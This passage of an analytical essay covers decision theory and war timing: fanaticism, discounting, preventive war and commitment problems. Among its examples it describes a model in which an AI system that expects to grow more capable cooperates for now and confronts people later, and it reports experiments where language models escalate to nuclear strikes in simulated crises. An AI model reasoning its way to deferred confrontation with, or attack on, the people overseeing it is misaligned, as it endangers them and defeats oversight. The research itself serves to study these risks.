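A related proposal assigns zero probability to troublesome gambles. Kosonen objects that probabilities should depend on evidence, not on the trouble they cause. Hanson can reply that his penalty reflects how few people could hold such power. That reason is weaker when an agent is protecting its own long future, because an agent can be expected to have unusual influence over its own life. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *what is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, defends such priors as the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger, but accepts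 that an agent with them might still take some long shots.

### Accepting fanaticism

*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. Suppose one option is certain to do a modest amount of good, and another has a tiny chance of doing a vast amount. The total good in the world also depends on facts that neither option can change, such as how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

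If the agent is uncertain about those facts in the right way, the long shot gives the world at least as good a chance as the safe option of reaching any given total. The long shot is therefore better while the agent is uncertain. This can be true only if the long shot would still be better after at least one thing the agent could learn about Egypt. Since facts about Egypt should make no difference to the choice, the long shot must be better whatever they are. With gains and losses reversed, the same argument favours a guaranteed sacrifice over a tiny chance of a vast loss.

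Russell (2021) examines this argument in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, and Kosonen draws on that work to show that fanatics cannot accept all of the argument's premises. In the example, one St Petersburg gamble yields happy lives, and a second version always yields one life more. The second is plainly better. But a fanatic values the first gamble above any finite number of lives, so once the second gamble's result is known, the fanatic would rather have the first gamble, whatever that result is. The principle used in the Egypt argument then implies that the second gamble cannot be better. Fanatics who still prefer the second gamble are also open to a money pump, because they would pay $50 to prevent themselves from later paying $100 to swap its result for the first gamble.

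The opposing view still faces a problem if this argument is rejected. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) shows that fully satisfying the intuitions against fanaticism conflicts with three plausible principles: a ban on circular preferences, a weak rule about choosing plainly better options, and the assumption that any outcome could be better or worse.

Fanaticism has its most extreme consequences when a payoff could be infinite. Beckstead and Thomas show that a fanatic will prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. With one more assumption, the fanatic will accept any finite loss to make the infinite payoff slightly more likely. Such a fanatic would choose between attack and peace based only on which made an infinite future more likely, however small the difference and however many lives were lost.

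Beckstead and Thomas suggest that fanatics might still behave much like everyone else, because helping humanity to survive and flourish may also be the best way to reach an infinite payoff. But their reasons would be strange. For example, a fanatic would avoid smoking mainly to live until someone discovers how to provide infinite value. Barrett thinks fanatics would still have to keep looking for tiny differences in the probability of infinite value (*In Defence of Moderation*).

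Even an agent that thinks fanaticism is probably wrong may have to act on it. Suppose the agent is unsure which theory of value is right, so it adds up the utilities each theory assigns, giving each theory some weight. If one theory's utility has no upper limit, neither does the total. Reducing that theory's weight to one in a million means only that the possible gain must be a million times larger before it dominates the decision. The agent can avoid this by acting only on the theory it finds most credible, a view that Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman have defended.

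The table compares the approaches for agents that give every period equal weight before any ceiling applies. It uses Buffon's threshold and the utility formula above.

| Approach | One-in-a-million chance of ruin today | Same chance in each of a million periods | One-in-10-quadrillion chance of a loss of unlimited size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on utility | An agent near the ceiling may give up a large share of its reward to remove the threat | Removal is worth about 847,000 periods | The agent attacks only if this costs almost no utility |
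| Ignoring small probabilities | The agent ignores the threat | The agent ignores it period by period but attacks if it considers the periods together and the cost is acceptable | The agent ignores the threat |
| Leverage penalty | Little effect if only the agent's own future is at stake | Little effect if only the agent's own future is at stake | If the loss is other people's lives, the decision depends on the evidence and not on how many |
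| Accepting fanaticism | Removal is worth a millionth of the agent's future | Removal is worth about 368,000 periods | The agent will pay any finite cost, unless attacking creates an equal or greater chance of such a loss |

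## Attacking now, waiting, and the effect of deadlines

Patience gives an agent more reason to remove a threat, but it doesn't determine when the agent should attack. Saklakov's AI system could ignore later dates because its chance of success and its costs never changed. Suppose instead that an attack would succeed with probability q now and q′ next period. As before, success makes the agent permanently safe and failure destroys it.

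Attacking now is worth qr/(1 − γ). If the agent waits one period, it collects r, survives the threat with probability 1 − p and then attacks, which is worth

r + γ(1 − p)q′r/(1 − γ).

Dividing both values by r/(1 − γ), the value of a safe future, shows that waiting is better when

(1 − γ) + γ(1 − p)q′ > q.

The first term is the reward the agent is sure to collect while it waits. The second is its chance of surviving the wait and then winning, discounted by one period.

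With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, an agent with a 60 per cent chance of success should attack at once if that chance will stay the same, but wait if it will rise to 60.2 per cent next period. If the hazard is 10 per cent per period, the chance has to rise to about 66 per cent to justify waiting, because the threat is much more likely to strike first.

More patience raises this threshold only slightly. As γ approaches one, the condition becomes (1 − p)q′ > q, so at p = 0.01 even an agent that hardly discounts will wait for a rise to 60.7 per cent. Against the one-in-a-million neighbour, it will wait for a rise of less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

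An agent whose chances of success keep improving may wait a long time. Suppose an attack now has a 40 per cent chance of failing, and each period of preparation cuts that chance by a hundredth of its current level.

| Discount factor γ | Hazard per period | Periods the agent waits | Chance of failure when it attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 19 | 33% |
| 0.999999 | 1 in 100 | 0 | 40% |
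| 0.99 | 1 in a million | 895 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 0.999999 | 1 in a million | 826 | 1 in 10,000 |

The length of the wait depends far more on the hazard than on the agent's patience. The agent in the last row values its future at 600,000 periods of reward if it must attack at once, but at about 999,000 if it can prepare first. It leaves the neighbour alone for 826 periods and then attacks. In Saklakov's model, an AI system that expected to grow more capable could likewise cooperate for now and confront people later.

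### Waiting in order to learn

Waiting is better in these examples because a failed attack is final. If failure did no harm, the agent could attack now and try again next period with the better odds.

Economists have studied the same choice in business. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compare a firm's opportunity to make an irreversible investment with a financial option, which its holder can use now or keep for later. Investing uses up the option, so the firm should invest only if the project is worth more than its cost plus the value of being able to wait and learn more.

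An attack is also hard to reverse, and waiting can be worthwhile even if the odds of success never improve. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the neighbour is hostile and poses a hazard of 2 per cent per period, and a 20 per cent chance that it is harmless. An attack has a 60 per cent chance of success whenever the agent makes it, and γ is 0.99. Attacking now is worth 60 periods of reward, and never attacking is worth about 47. If scouts will report next period on whether the neighbour is hostile, waiting for them is worth about 67, because the agent can then attack a hostile neighbour and keep its entire future if the neighbour is harmless. Without the scouts, waiting a period would leave the agent slightly worse off than attacking at once.

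Waiting usually risks only some of a firm's income, but it may lead to an agent's destruction. If a hostile neighbour posed a hazard of 20 per cent per period, waiting for the scouts would be worth slightly less than attacking immediately. Waiting therefore makes sense only if the agent learns or prepares faster than the danger accumulates.

### Gambling when few periods remain

An agent with a short horizon has less reason to remove a threat, but it can also become aggressive because it has little to lose.

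*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) models an agent that starts with a budget and chooses an action in each of T rounds. Each reward or loss changes the budget, and if the budget reaches zero, the agent must stop. The agent maximises its expected total reward, with no built-in preference for risk or safety. But it cannot lose more than it has, so a loss of 100 takes only 10 from an agent with a budget of 10. The paper treats this as a form of limited liability, like that of a company's shareholders.

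This cap on losses encourages the agent to gamble, while the rewards it could earn in later rounds encourage it to survive. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget picks the action with the highest expected reward. With a small budget, it tends to choose safe actions when many rounds remain and risky ones when few remain.

In one of their examples, a silver coin always pays $1 and a gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The gold coin gains nothing on average, so an agent that had to bear the whole loss would always choose silver. The table shows how much money an agent can expect to finish with if it starts with $1 and plays optimally after the first round.

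| Rounds to play | Silver coin first | Gold coin first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $5.50 |
| 3 | $6.50 | $6.88 |
| 10 | $11.00 | $10.00 |

In a one-round game, losing on the gold coin costs the agent only its single dollar. In a ten-round game, it also costs the agent nine more rounds of earnings.

A second example concerns an AI assistant whose user leaves when their satisfaction reaches zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always adds 1 to satisfaction. It can give a moderate answer, which adds 10 with probability 0.9 and subtracts 20 otherwise, or a very detailed one, which adds 10 with probability 0.95 and subtracts 100 otherwise. The moderate answer is best on average, with an expected gain of 7 against 4.5 for the detailed one. But if satisfaction is at 10 and one round remains, the assistant can lose at most 10. The expected gains are then 8 for the moderate answer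 and 9 for the detailed one, so the assistant gives the detailed answer and risks the worst outcome. In one of the paper's calculations, the agent still chooses the risky action with a horizon of 100 rounds, but not with a horizon of 200.

Larger penalties don't solve this problem, because the agent already expects to lose everything if things go badly. Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that a designer who wants to rule out a disastrous outcome must raise the reward for actions that cannot lead to it. If no such action exists, changing the rewards may not work. The same reasoning suggests that threatening harsher retaliation will not deter a leader who expects any defeat to end in losing power and being killed, though better peace terms might.

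This model includes no rival to attack, so applying it to war is an inference. It applies when an attack can benefit the attacker before its horizon and the resulting losses either come later or exceed what the attacker has left to lose. Anyone proposing to make AI agents safer by shortening their horizons has to account for such cases.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the coin game to five language models, as an illustration, not a statistical test. Three of them, OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. All three chose the gold coin with three rounds to play and the silver coin with ten. The other two models chose silver in both games. The reasoning models also chose silver in the three-round game when the prompt told them to answer quickly.

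This fits the theory, but Gemini's calculations show another reason its answer changed. It capped its losses at the money it had in the three-round game, but counted the full $10 loss in the ten-round game. If losses count in full, silver is better for any number of rounds, so the switch doesn't show that Gemini weighed the number of rounds correctly.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

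*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which three language models (OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. Nine were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

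In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither side saw the other's choice in advance. The models chose from 30 options described in words, ranging from complete surrender to an all-out nuclear attack. Payne gave each option a number hidden from the models. These included 0 for returning to the starting position, 450 for a limited nuclear strike, 850 for a threat to destroy major cities and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

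Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. In games with a deadline, the side with more territory at the deadline won.

| Model | Wins, open-ended | Wins, with deadline | Average action, open-ended | Average action, with deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
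| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

Excluding games that a model played against itself, GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero in open-ended games to 75 per cent in deadline games, while Claude's fell from 100 to 33 per cent. GPT-5.2's median peak escalation level was 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) in open-ended games and 900 in deadline games. It used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in all deadline games.

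Claude's behaviour hardly changed between the two kinds of game. Its median peak was around 850 in both, and it never escalated to all-out nuclear war. Its lower win rate with deadlines is weak evidence that deadlines affect Claude, because its record fell mainly due to GPT-5.2 fighting differently. Claude won all three open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three with deadlines, while its record against Gemini fell only from 3–0 to 2–1.

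In one deadline game, two sides competed for mineral deposits, and the side with more territory after turn 15 would take them all. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and reasoned that there was "no future turn to recover". It ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. In another game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won.

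GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war without choosing it. The simulation included random accidents that could make a nuclear action more extreme, and these raised its choices from 950 and 725 to 1,000. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out nuclear war.

No model ever made a concession, although eight of the thirty options were concessions. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of all choices.

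### How much of the change came from the deadline

GPT-5.2 behaved in the mineral game as the model of limited budgets would predict. Defeat at the deadline was total, so by the last turn a failed gamble could be little worse than doing nothing. But the experiment cannot show how much of the overall change deadlines caused.

The number of games is small. If deadlines made no difference and the games were independent, all six of GPT-5.2's wins would fall among its eight deadline games about 3 per cent of the time. It also faced a different mix of opponents in the two conditions. Three of its four open-ended games against other models were against Claude, which had the best overall record, while five of its eight deadline games were against Gemini, which had the worst.

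A more serious difficulty is that the deadline games used different stories. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), the university's summary of the research, describes GPT-5.2 escalating "when explicit deadlines were introduced". That wording could suggest that Payne added deadlines to the same crises. In fact, the open-ended games concerned a test of an alliance and the rise of a rival power. The four deadline scenarios often gave the models stronger reasons to use nuclear weapons:

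- In the First Strike scenario, intelligence reports warned of an imminent nuclear attack, and the instructions added that the side that struck first would probably survive.
- In the Regime Survival scenario, defeat meant prison or execution for the country's leaders, and the instructions called for considering every option, despite the taboo on nuclear weapons.
- In the Standoff scenario, the models learned that conventional forces were unlikely to bring a decisive result.
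- In the mineral scenario, the losing side would get nothing.

*Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a short article about the study, quotes GPT-5.2 defending a nuclear escalation under a deadline as "rational under existential stakes". The model justified the escalation by what it stood to lose, not by how little time it had.

The First Strike games also reached all-out nuclear war long before their deadline of 15 turns. Gemini chose it on turn 4, and GPT-5.2 reached it on turn 5, when an accident escalated its final nuclear warning. Both models had been told to expect an attack, so their behaviour looks more like pre-emption than a last-minute gamble. Half of all the deadline games ended more than two turns before time ran out.

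Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from the rest of each scenario, but argues that each model behaved consistently enough across scenarios to point to time pressure. Payne also mentions early rounds of the First Strike scenario without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate even though it had been told that survival required striking first. These rounds are the closest thing to a direct comparison and support Payne's reading, but they do not appear to be among the 21 games, and the paper gives no figures for them.

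The mineral scenario is the best evidence among the 21 games, because it had a strict deadline but no threat to the country's survival. GPT-5.2 won both of its games there and peaked between 450 and 725, compared with 125 to 450 in its open-ended games. Two games are too few to show how large the effect is, and the winner-takes-all rule may have mattered as much as the deadline.

Payne suggests that GPT-5.2's usual restraint comes from training that rewarded answers people rated as harmless. On this view, the training makes escalation less likely but does not rule it out, and the model can still escalate when it faces certain defeat. Even in its most extreme choices, GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets. Payne notes that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this explanation.

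The game's rules also favoured escalation. The more extreme action usually gained territory, so restrained players tended to lose with or without a deadline. GPT-5.2's win rate therefore mostly reflects how willing it was to escalate and does not show that escalation would work in a real crisis.

Newer models, which may behave differently, have replaced all three that Payne tested. Payne calls for larger tournaments that also track changes between generations of models, and reports that some further work is under way. A stronger test would run the same crisis many times with and without an enforced deadline, keeping the opponents and stakes the same.

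### Why declining powers may attack too late

Human leaders can make the opposite mistake and wait until a preventive war has become much harder to win. *International Relations and the Psychology of Time Horizons* (Krebs and Rapport, 2012) offers an explanation based on construal-level theory, from psychology. According to the theory, people picture distant events abstractly and think more about whether an outcome is desirable, while they picture near events concretely and think more about whether an action is feasible.

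Krebs and Rapport use the theory to explain why declining powers start preventive wars too late. While the decline is still far off, its consequences seem abstract, but the difficulties of fighting a war now are easy to picture. As the decline approaches, its consequences become as vivid as the difficulties of war, but by then the state has lost much of its advantage.

Such a delay can eliminate the gain from attacking. Suppose a state with γ = 0.99 faces a hazard of 1 per cent per period, and its chance of winning a war will fall from 80 to 50 per cent over the next ten periods. Attacking now is worth 80 periods of reward. Attacking after ten periods is worth about 50, which is no better than never attacking.

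Construal is only one possible reason for a late war. A declining state may also have waited because it hoped to learn that its rival was peaceful, or because it discounted the distant danger. Either reason could have justified waiting, given what the state knew and valued, even if it later regretted the result. The date of a war therefore cannot show which explanation is correct. Records of how leaders discussed the danger would be better evidence, especially if the same leaders spoke of their country's decline in general terms at first and in practical detail as it came closer.

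## When a longer shared future leads to peace and when to war

The removal value doesn't account for the possibility that rivals will grow stronger, bargain or hit back. When two sides can respond to each other, a longer future can make them more peaceful or more warlike, depending mostly on how well off an attacker would be after the attack.

### How repeated dealings can keep the peace

The usual argument for peace starts from the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which attacking is always each side's better choice but leaves both worse off than peace would. Salib and Goldstein's game is an example, and game theorists label its four payoffs as follows:

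- R, the reward each side gets if both keep the peace, is 3,000.
- P, the punishment each side gets if both attack, is 1,000.
- T, the temptation, is the 5,000 that a lone attacker gets. (In this section T does not stand for the planning horizon.)
- S, the "sucker's payoff", is the zero that the victim gets.

Suppose that the two sides meet in every period instead of only once, and that each keeps the peace until the other attacks and then attacks in every later period. Peace is worth R/(1 − γ) to each side. Attacking brings T once and P in every later period, which is worth T + γP/(1 − γ). Keeping the peace is at least as good when

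γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, γ must be at least 0.5 for peace to be worth as much as attacking. At γ = 0.9, peace is worth 30,000 and attacking only 14,000. At γ = 0.3, peace is worth about 4,300 and attacking about 5,400. An attacker gains 2,000 once and then loses 2,000 in every later period, so the more it cares about later periods, the less attractive attacking becomes.

Robert Axelrod made the argument famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), where he used payoffs in the same proportions. McBride and Skaperdas note in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (2009) that economists have since applied the argument to firms that tacitly collude on prices and to the survival of political institutions.

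Patience makes peace possible in this game but doesn't guarantee it. If each side expects the other to attack in every period, attacking is the best reply at any discount factor. Experiments with people have given mixed results. Tingley cites early studies in which repetition raised cooperation only slightly or inconsistently, and a later study by Pedro Dal Bó that found a clearer effect. Dal Bó compared games of a known length with games that had the same average length but could continue after any round. He found that the chance of continuing affected cooperation, not just the number of rounds.

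### Attacks that leave nobody to punish the attacker

A threat to retaliate deters an attack only if the victim would survive to carry it out. Fearon imagines two gunslingers in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a gunfight that might kill him. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. Fearon argues that lengthening their shared future would not help, because a dead gunslinger can't retaliate.

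Suppose an attack in Salib and Goldstein's game permanently destroys the victim, and the attacker then earns x in every later period. The comparison is the same as before, with x in place of P.

| Attacker's later income per period (x) | When peace is at least as good as attacking |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | γ is 0.5 or more |
| 2,000 | γ is about 0.67 or more |
| 3,000 | Never; attacking is better by 2,000 at every γ |
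| 5,000 | Never; attacking is better by 4,000 at γ = 0.5 and by 20,000 at γ = 0.9 |

Patience therefore favours peace if the attacker's later income would be lower than its income in peace, which is 3,000 here, and war if it would be higher. It favoured peace for Axelrod's trench units, because a unit that broke an informal truce could kill some of the men opposite but would presumably still face an enemy the next day. It favours war for the gunslingers, provided that each would live at least as well without the other.

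Bargaining may not prevent war if striking first gives a large enough advantage. Suppose two states share an income of one unit per period, and whichever strikes first has a 60 per cent chance of winning all of it for good. War costs each state half a unit. Each will keep the peace only if its share is at least 0.6 − 0.5(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.7 each needs 0.45 units, so an equal split satisfies both. At γ = 0.9 each needs 0.55, and no split can satisfy both.

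Fearon doubts that this problem has caused many wars by itself. In 1914 European leaders thought striking first gave a great advantage, but they had previously lived at peace with the same weapons. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages leave fewer workable bargains and so make other causes of war more dangerous.

### A declining party and a rising one

Fearon's model of preventive war does not depend on an advantage from striking first. A rising state, A, and a declining state, B, share an income of one unit per period. In each period A proposes a division, and B either accepts it or goes to war. The winner keeps the whole income from then on. War costs B a one-time amount c. A's chance of winning is p₁ in the first period and a higher value, p₂, in every later period.

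Once A is stronger, it will offer B only just enough to prevent a war. A war would then be worth (1 − p₂)/(1 − γ) − c to B, so A offers 1 − p₂ − c(1 − γ) per period. In the first period A can offer at most the entire unit. The best that B can get from peace is therefore

1 + γ(1 − p₂ − c(1 − γ))/(1 − γ).

An immediate war is worth (1 − p₁)/(1 − γ) − c to B. This is more than the best possible peace when

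γp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − γ)².

As γ rises, the left-hand side grows and the right-hand side shrinks. Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 30 to 70 per cent and c is 0.2. B then attacks if γ is above 0.5. At γ = 0.7, war is worth about 2.13 units to B and the best possible peace only 1.56. At γ = 0.3, war is worth 0.8 and the best possible peace about 1.07. If B faces a smaller decline, it must be more patient to choose war. For example, if A's chance rises only from 50 to 55 per cent, B attacks only if γ is above about 0.91.

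War wastes resources here, and Fearon argues that when it does, there is nearly always some settlement that both sides would prefer. If A also loses 0.2 units in a war, any permanent division that gave B between 0.64 and 0.76 units per period would be better for both at γ = 0.7. The commitment problem rules this out, because B knows that A would cut B's share to 0.24 once A was stronger. B also cannot bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms. If it could, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would have no need to fight now.

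The agent with a one-in-a-million neighbour feared destruction, but B does not expect A ever to attack. Fearon stresses that a declining state attacks to avoid the peace it would later have to accept. In 1914, for example, German and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would pursue a bolder policy in the Balkans and so endanger Austria-Hungary. A Russian promise of restraint would have been worthless, because a stronger Russia could have broken it and Austria would have had to accept the result. Fearon thinks this fear made the leaders more willing to risk a war but did not cause the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

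The model also does not explain some wars. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that rising states in the model have every reason to keep the peace while they grow, yet Germany and Japan were weak and rising when they went to war in the Second World War.

### When patience is not enough

Fearon treats the cost of war as a one-time loss, which matters less and less as the horizon grows. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, considers wars that permanently destroy a share d of the income the two sides are fighting over. If the rising side's chance of winning goes up by Δ, even an extremely patient declining state attacks only if

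Δ(1 − d) > d.

With the same rise from 30 to 70 per cent, this condition fails once war destroys more than about 29 per cent of the income.

| Share of income that war destroys for good | Discount factor above which the declining state attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.59 |
| 20% | 0.79 |
| 30% | It never attacks |

Powell concludes that commitment problems lead to war when shifts in power are large and fast. How fast a shift must be depends on the declining state's horizon. Suppose war destroys 10 per cent of the income and the rise from 30 to 70 per cent takes ten periods instead of one. Even if the rising state gave up all the income during those ten periods, the declining state would attack if γ were above about 0.95, compared with 0.59 for the sudden shift. A state with an effective horizon of five periods has plenty of time to enjoy what it has during a ten-period decline,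 but the same decline is almost immediate for a state that looks a hundred periods ahead. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems add to the risk of war as one state approaches artificial superintelligence.

### Fighting to save the cost of arms

A longer future can also lead to war between equals whose relative strength isn't changing. In an armed peace, both sides pay for weapons in every period. A war is costly and risky, but it may leave the winner with no enemy to arm against. The saving on arms continues for as long as the winner survives, so it can outweigh the cost of one war if the parties look far enough ahead. Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas modelled this choice between armed peace and war in a 2000 article subtitled *How the Future Matters*.

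Powell describes the same choice as one between deterring an enemy forever and trying to eliminate it. In *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) find that when the cost of war is low enough, even evenly matched countries attack each other to avoid future spending on arms. When the cost is very high, they stay at peace. At intermediate costs, there is some chance of war in every period, although peace may last a long time.

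In McBride and Skaperdas's simple version, two players compete for a prize of 100 points in each round. If they settle, each receives half the prize and spends 30 points on arms, which leaves 20. If either chooses conflict, each has an even chance of winning. Both spend 30 points on arms in the first round, and the conflict destroys 30 points of that round's prize, so the winner gets 40 and the loser loses 30. In each later round, the winner gets 100 points without arming, and the loser gets nothing.

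Conflict is therefore worth an average of 5 points to each player in the first round and 50 in every later one. Its total value is 5 + 50γ/(1 − γ), or 50/(1 − γ) − 45, while settlement is worth 20/(1 − γ). The two are equal when

30/(1 − γ) = 45,

which gives γ = 1/3. Conflict is better for players who are more patient than that. An attacker loses 15 points at first compared with settling, but its average later income is 50 points per round and not 20.

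Patience can also make an armed peace more expensive. In an extension of the model where each side chooses its arms spending, both spend more when they care more about the future because more is at stake. If a conflict destroys half of one round's prize, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles their spending.

McBride and Skaperdas suggest that this reasoning helped to prolong the First World War. Once the trenches had produced a stalemate, both sides knew how strong the enemy was and how much the war was costing, but either could still gain long-term dominance by winning. The soldiers Axelrod describes could not gain such dominance by breaking a truce.

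### How people behaved in the laboratory

Tingley tested Fearon's model on students playing for money, 36 in each of two conditions. After each period, play continued with probability 0.3 in one condition and 0.7 in the other, and this probability served as the discount factor. The rising player's chance of winning rose from 30 per cent in the first period to 70 per cent in later ones, and rejecting an offer cost each player 0.2 units. These numbers match the example above, so the model predicts that declining players will accept a good enough first offer when the continuation probability is 0.3 and reject every first offer when it is 0.7.

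Each student played every other student in the session once and then played them all again. The table shows the share of first-period offers that declining players rejected in the second repetition.

| Share offered to the declining player | Rejected at 0.3 | Rejected at 0.7 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 63% | 0.08 |
| At least 0.5 | 45% | 61% | below 0.05 |
| At least 0.7 | 35% | 61% | below 0.01 |

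The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large in the predicted direction if the chance of continuing had no effect. For all offers together, it is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Players also made more generous offers when the future was longer, which hides part of the effect unless we compare only similar offers.

The effect is much smaller than the model predicts. With the longer future, declining players accepted more than a third of offers that they should always have rejected. With the shorter future, many of the rejections fit the model, because the average offer was 0.63, below the 0.73 that a declining player should have required. Rejection rates were nearly equal in the first repetition, at 55 per cent with the shorter future and 54 per cent with the longer one, and Tingley attributes the later gap to learning. In a further test of the long-future condition,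 students who had just heard a lecture on repeated games were 9 percentage points more likely to reject, but the margin of error was large enough that there may have been no effect.

McBride and Skaperdas found a larger effect in an independent experiment. (Their results come from a 2009 draft of a paper published in 2014.) Seventy-two students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played the game described above, with settlement and conflict given the neutral labels "split" and "flip". The chance of another round was 0, 0.5 or 0.75. Each pair chose once for all their rounds, and a conflict started if either player chose "flip".

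| Chance of another round | Average value of settlement | Average value of conflict | Players who chose conflict | Pairs that ended in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 92% |

Players chose conflict more than twice as often when there might be later rounds. The small difference in conflict rates between 0.5 and 0.75 could easily be due to chance, and there would be no difference if all players switched from settlement to conflict at one third. But players still chose settlement about a third of the time at 0.75, even though conflict was worth nearly twice as much on average. McBride and Skaperdas mention dislike of risk, concern for fairness and misunderstanding as possible reasons.

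The study's statistical tests treat all 384 choices at each probability as independent, although they came from only 72 students, so the tests overstate how certain the result is. The pattern within individuals is better evidence. Thirty-nine of the students chose conflict more often at probabilities of both 0.5 and 0.75 than at 0, while only four chose it less often at both.

The two experiments test somewhat different reasons for fighting. In McBride and Skaperdas's game, conflict gives both players a higher average income when the future is long, because the winner's 100 points per round are more than the 40 that the two would share in an armed peace, so a player can choose conflict without distrusting the other. In Tingley's game, war always wastes money, and players reject offers because of what they expect a stronger partner to do later. Tingley's smaller effect is therefore the better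 evidence about the commitment problem. Neither game let players punish an opponent after a conflict, so neither shows how often people would cooperate if they could punish each other.

### What can restore peace

An enforceable agreement removes the commitment problem. With Tingley's numbers and γ = 0.7, the rising state will leave the declining one 0.24 units per period once it is stronger. If an outsider could guarantee the declining state about 0.49 units instead, and the rising state gave up all of the first period's income, war would no longer be worthwhile. The guarantee can be smaller than the roughly 0.7 units that the old balance of power would entitle the declining state to.

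A large enough payment at the start would also prevent the war. McBride and Skaperdas observe that Fearon's result depends on a limit to what one side can transfer to the other. In the example, the declining state needs about 0.57 units more than the first period's entire income. The rising state could pay up to about 0.97 units more than that income and still do better than in a war. But it would have to borrow the money, and a lender might also doubt its promises.

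The rising state may even gain by limiting its own rise. If its chance of winning rose only to 45 per cent, the declining state would accept peace in return for the first period's income. Peace would then be worth about 1.2 units to the rising state, compared with only 0.8 for war. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too, which gave the rivals less reason to attack.

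Concessions can make matters worse when they themselves shift the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands that Stalin apparently wanted for the defence of Leningrad, and war followed. Fearon writes that one of the Finns' main reasons was fear that Stalin would use the islands to demand more. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which the two sides never fight as long as each small concession changes the balance only slightly, but may fight if a single concession, such as a mountain pass, changes it abruptly.

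Parties that arm against each other need an agreement to limit arms. In McBride and Skaperdas's game with γ = 0.75, settlement becomes better than conflict if both players can reliably cut arms spending from 30 points per round to less than 5. A promise to disarm isn't enough, because a player who kept its weapons could exploit one who gave them up.

A third party that survives the attack can punish the attacker after the victim is destroyed. In the version of Salib and Goldstein's game in which the attacker earns 5,000 per period after destroying its victim, peace is never the better choice for the attacker. If a third party then fought or boycotted the attacker and reduced its income to 1,000, peace would be better for any attacker with γ above 0.5. A milder response that left the attacker with 3,000 or more would not deter it, however patient it was. The third party must also be willing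 to accept losses to punish an attacker that has not harmed it.

McBride and Skaperdas expect people who care more about the future to invest more in courts, independent officials and other institutions that enforce agreements. These institutions are expensive and take time to build, so patience may encourage peace in the long run even where it encourages war in the meantime.

All of these models assume that each side knows what the other wants. Uncertainty about the other side's aims can lead to war for different reasons.

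### When one side is more patient than the other

In the models discussed so far, both sides have the same discount factor. *Stall Wars* (Spaniel, Bils and Judd, 2020) shows that a difference in patience can cause a war even if the balance of power never changes. In its model, a war lasts several periods, and each side holds part of the disputed good until the war ends. A side that is likely to lose may still want to fight if it can hold most of the good during the war and cares little about what happens afterwards.

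Suppose A has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war but would hold only 20 per cent of the good while it lasts. Fighting costs each side 0.05 units per period. A's discount factor is 0.99 and B's is 0.8. The table shows the smallest permanent share each side would accept instead of fighting.

| Length of the war (periods) | Smallest share A accepts | Smallest share B accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
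| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Peace |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.69 | War |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.75 | War |
| 200 | 0.24 | 0.75 | Peace |

For a ten-period war, the two sides together demand 1.43 times what there is to divide. Both could gain from an agreement that B keeps its wartime share for ten periods and then hands most of it to A. But B would then rather fight to keep the good a little longer, so A would not trust the agreement. This problem does not arise if the war would end at once, because B has nothing to gain by stalling, or if it would last 200 periods, because victory is too far away to be worth much even to A.

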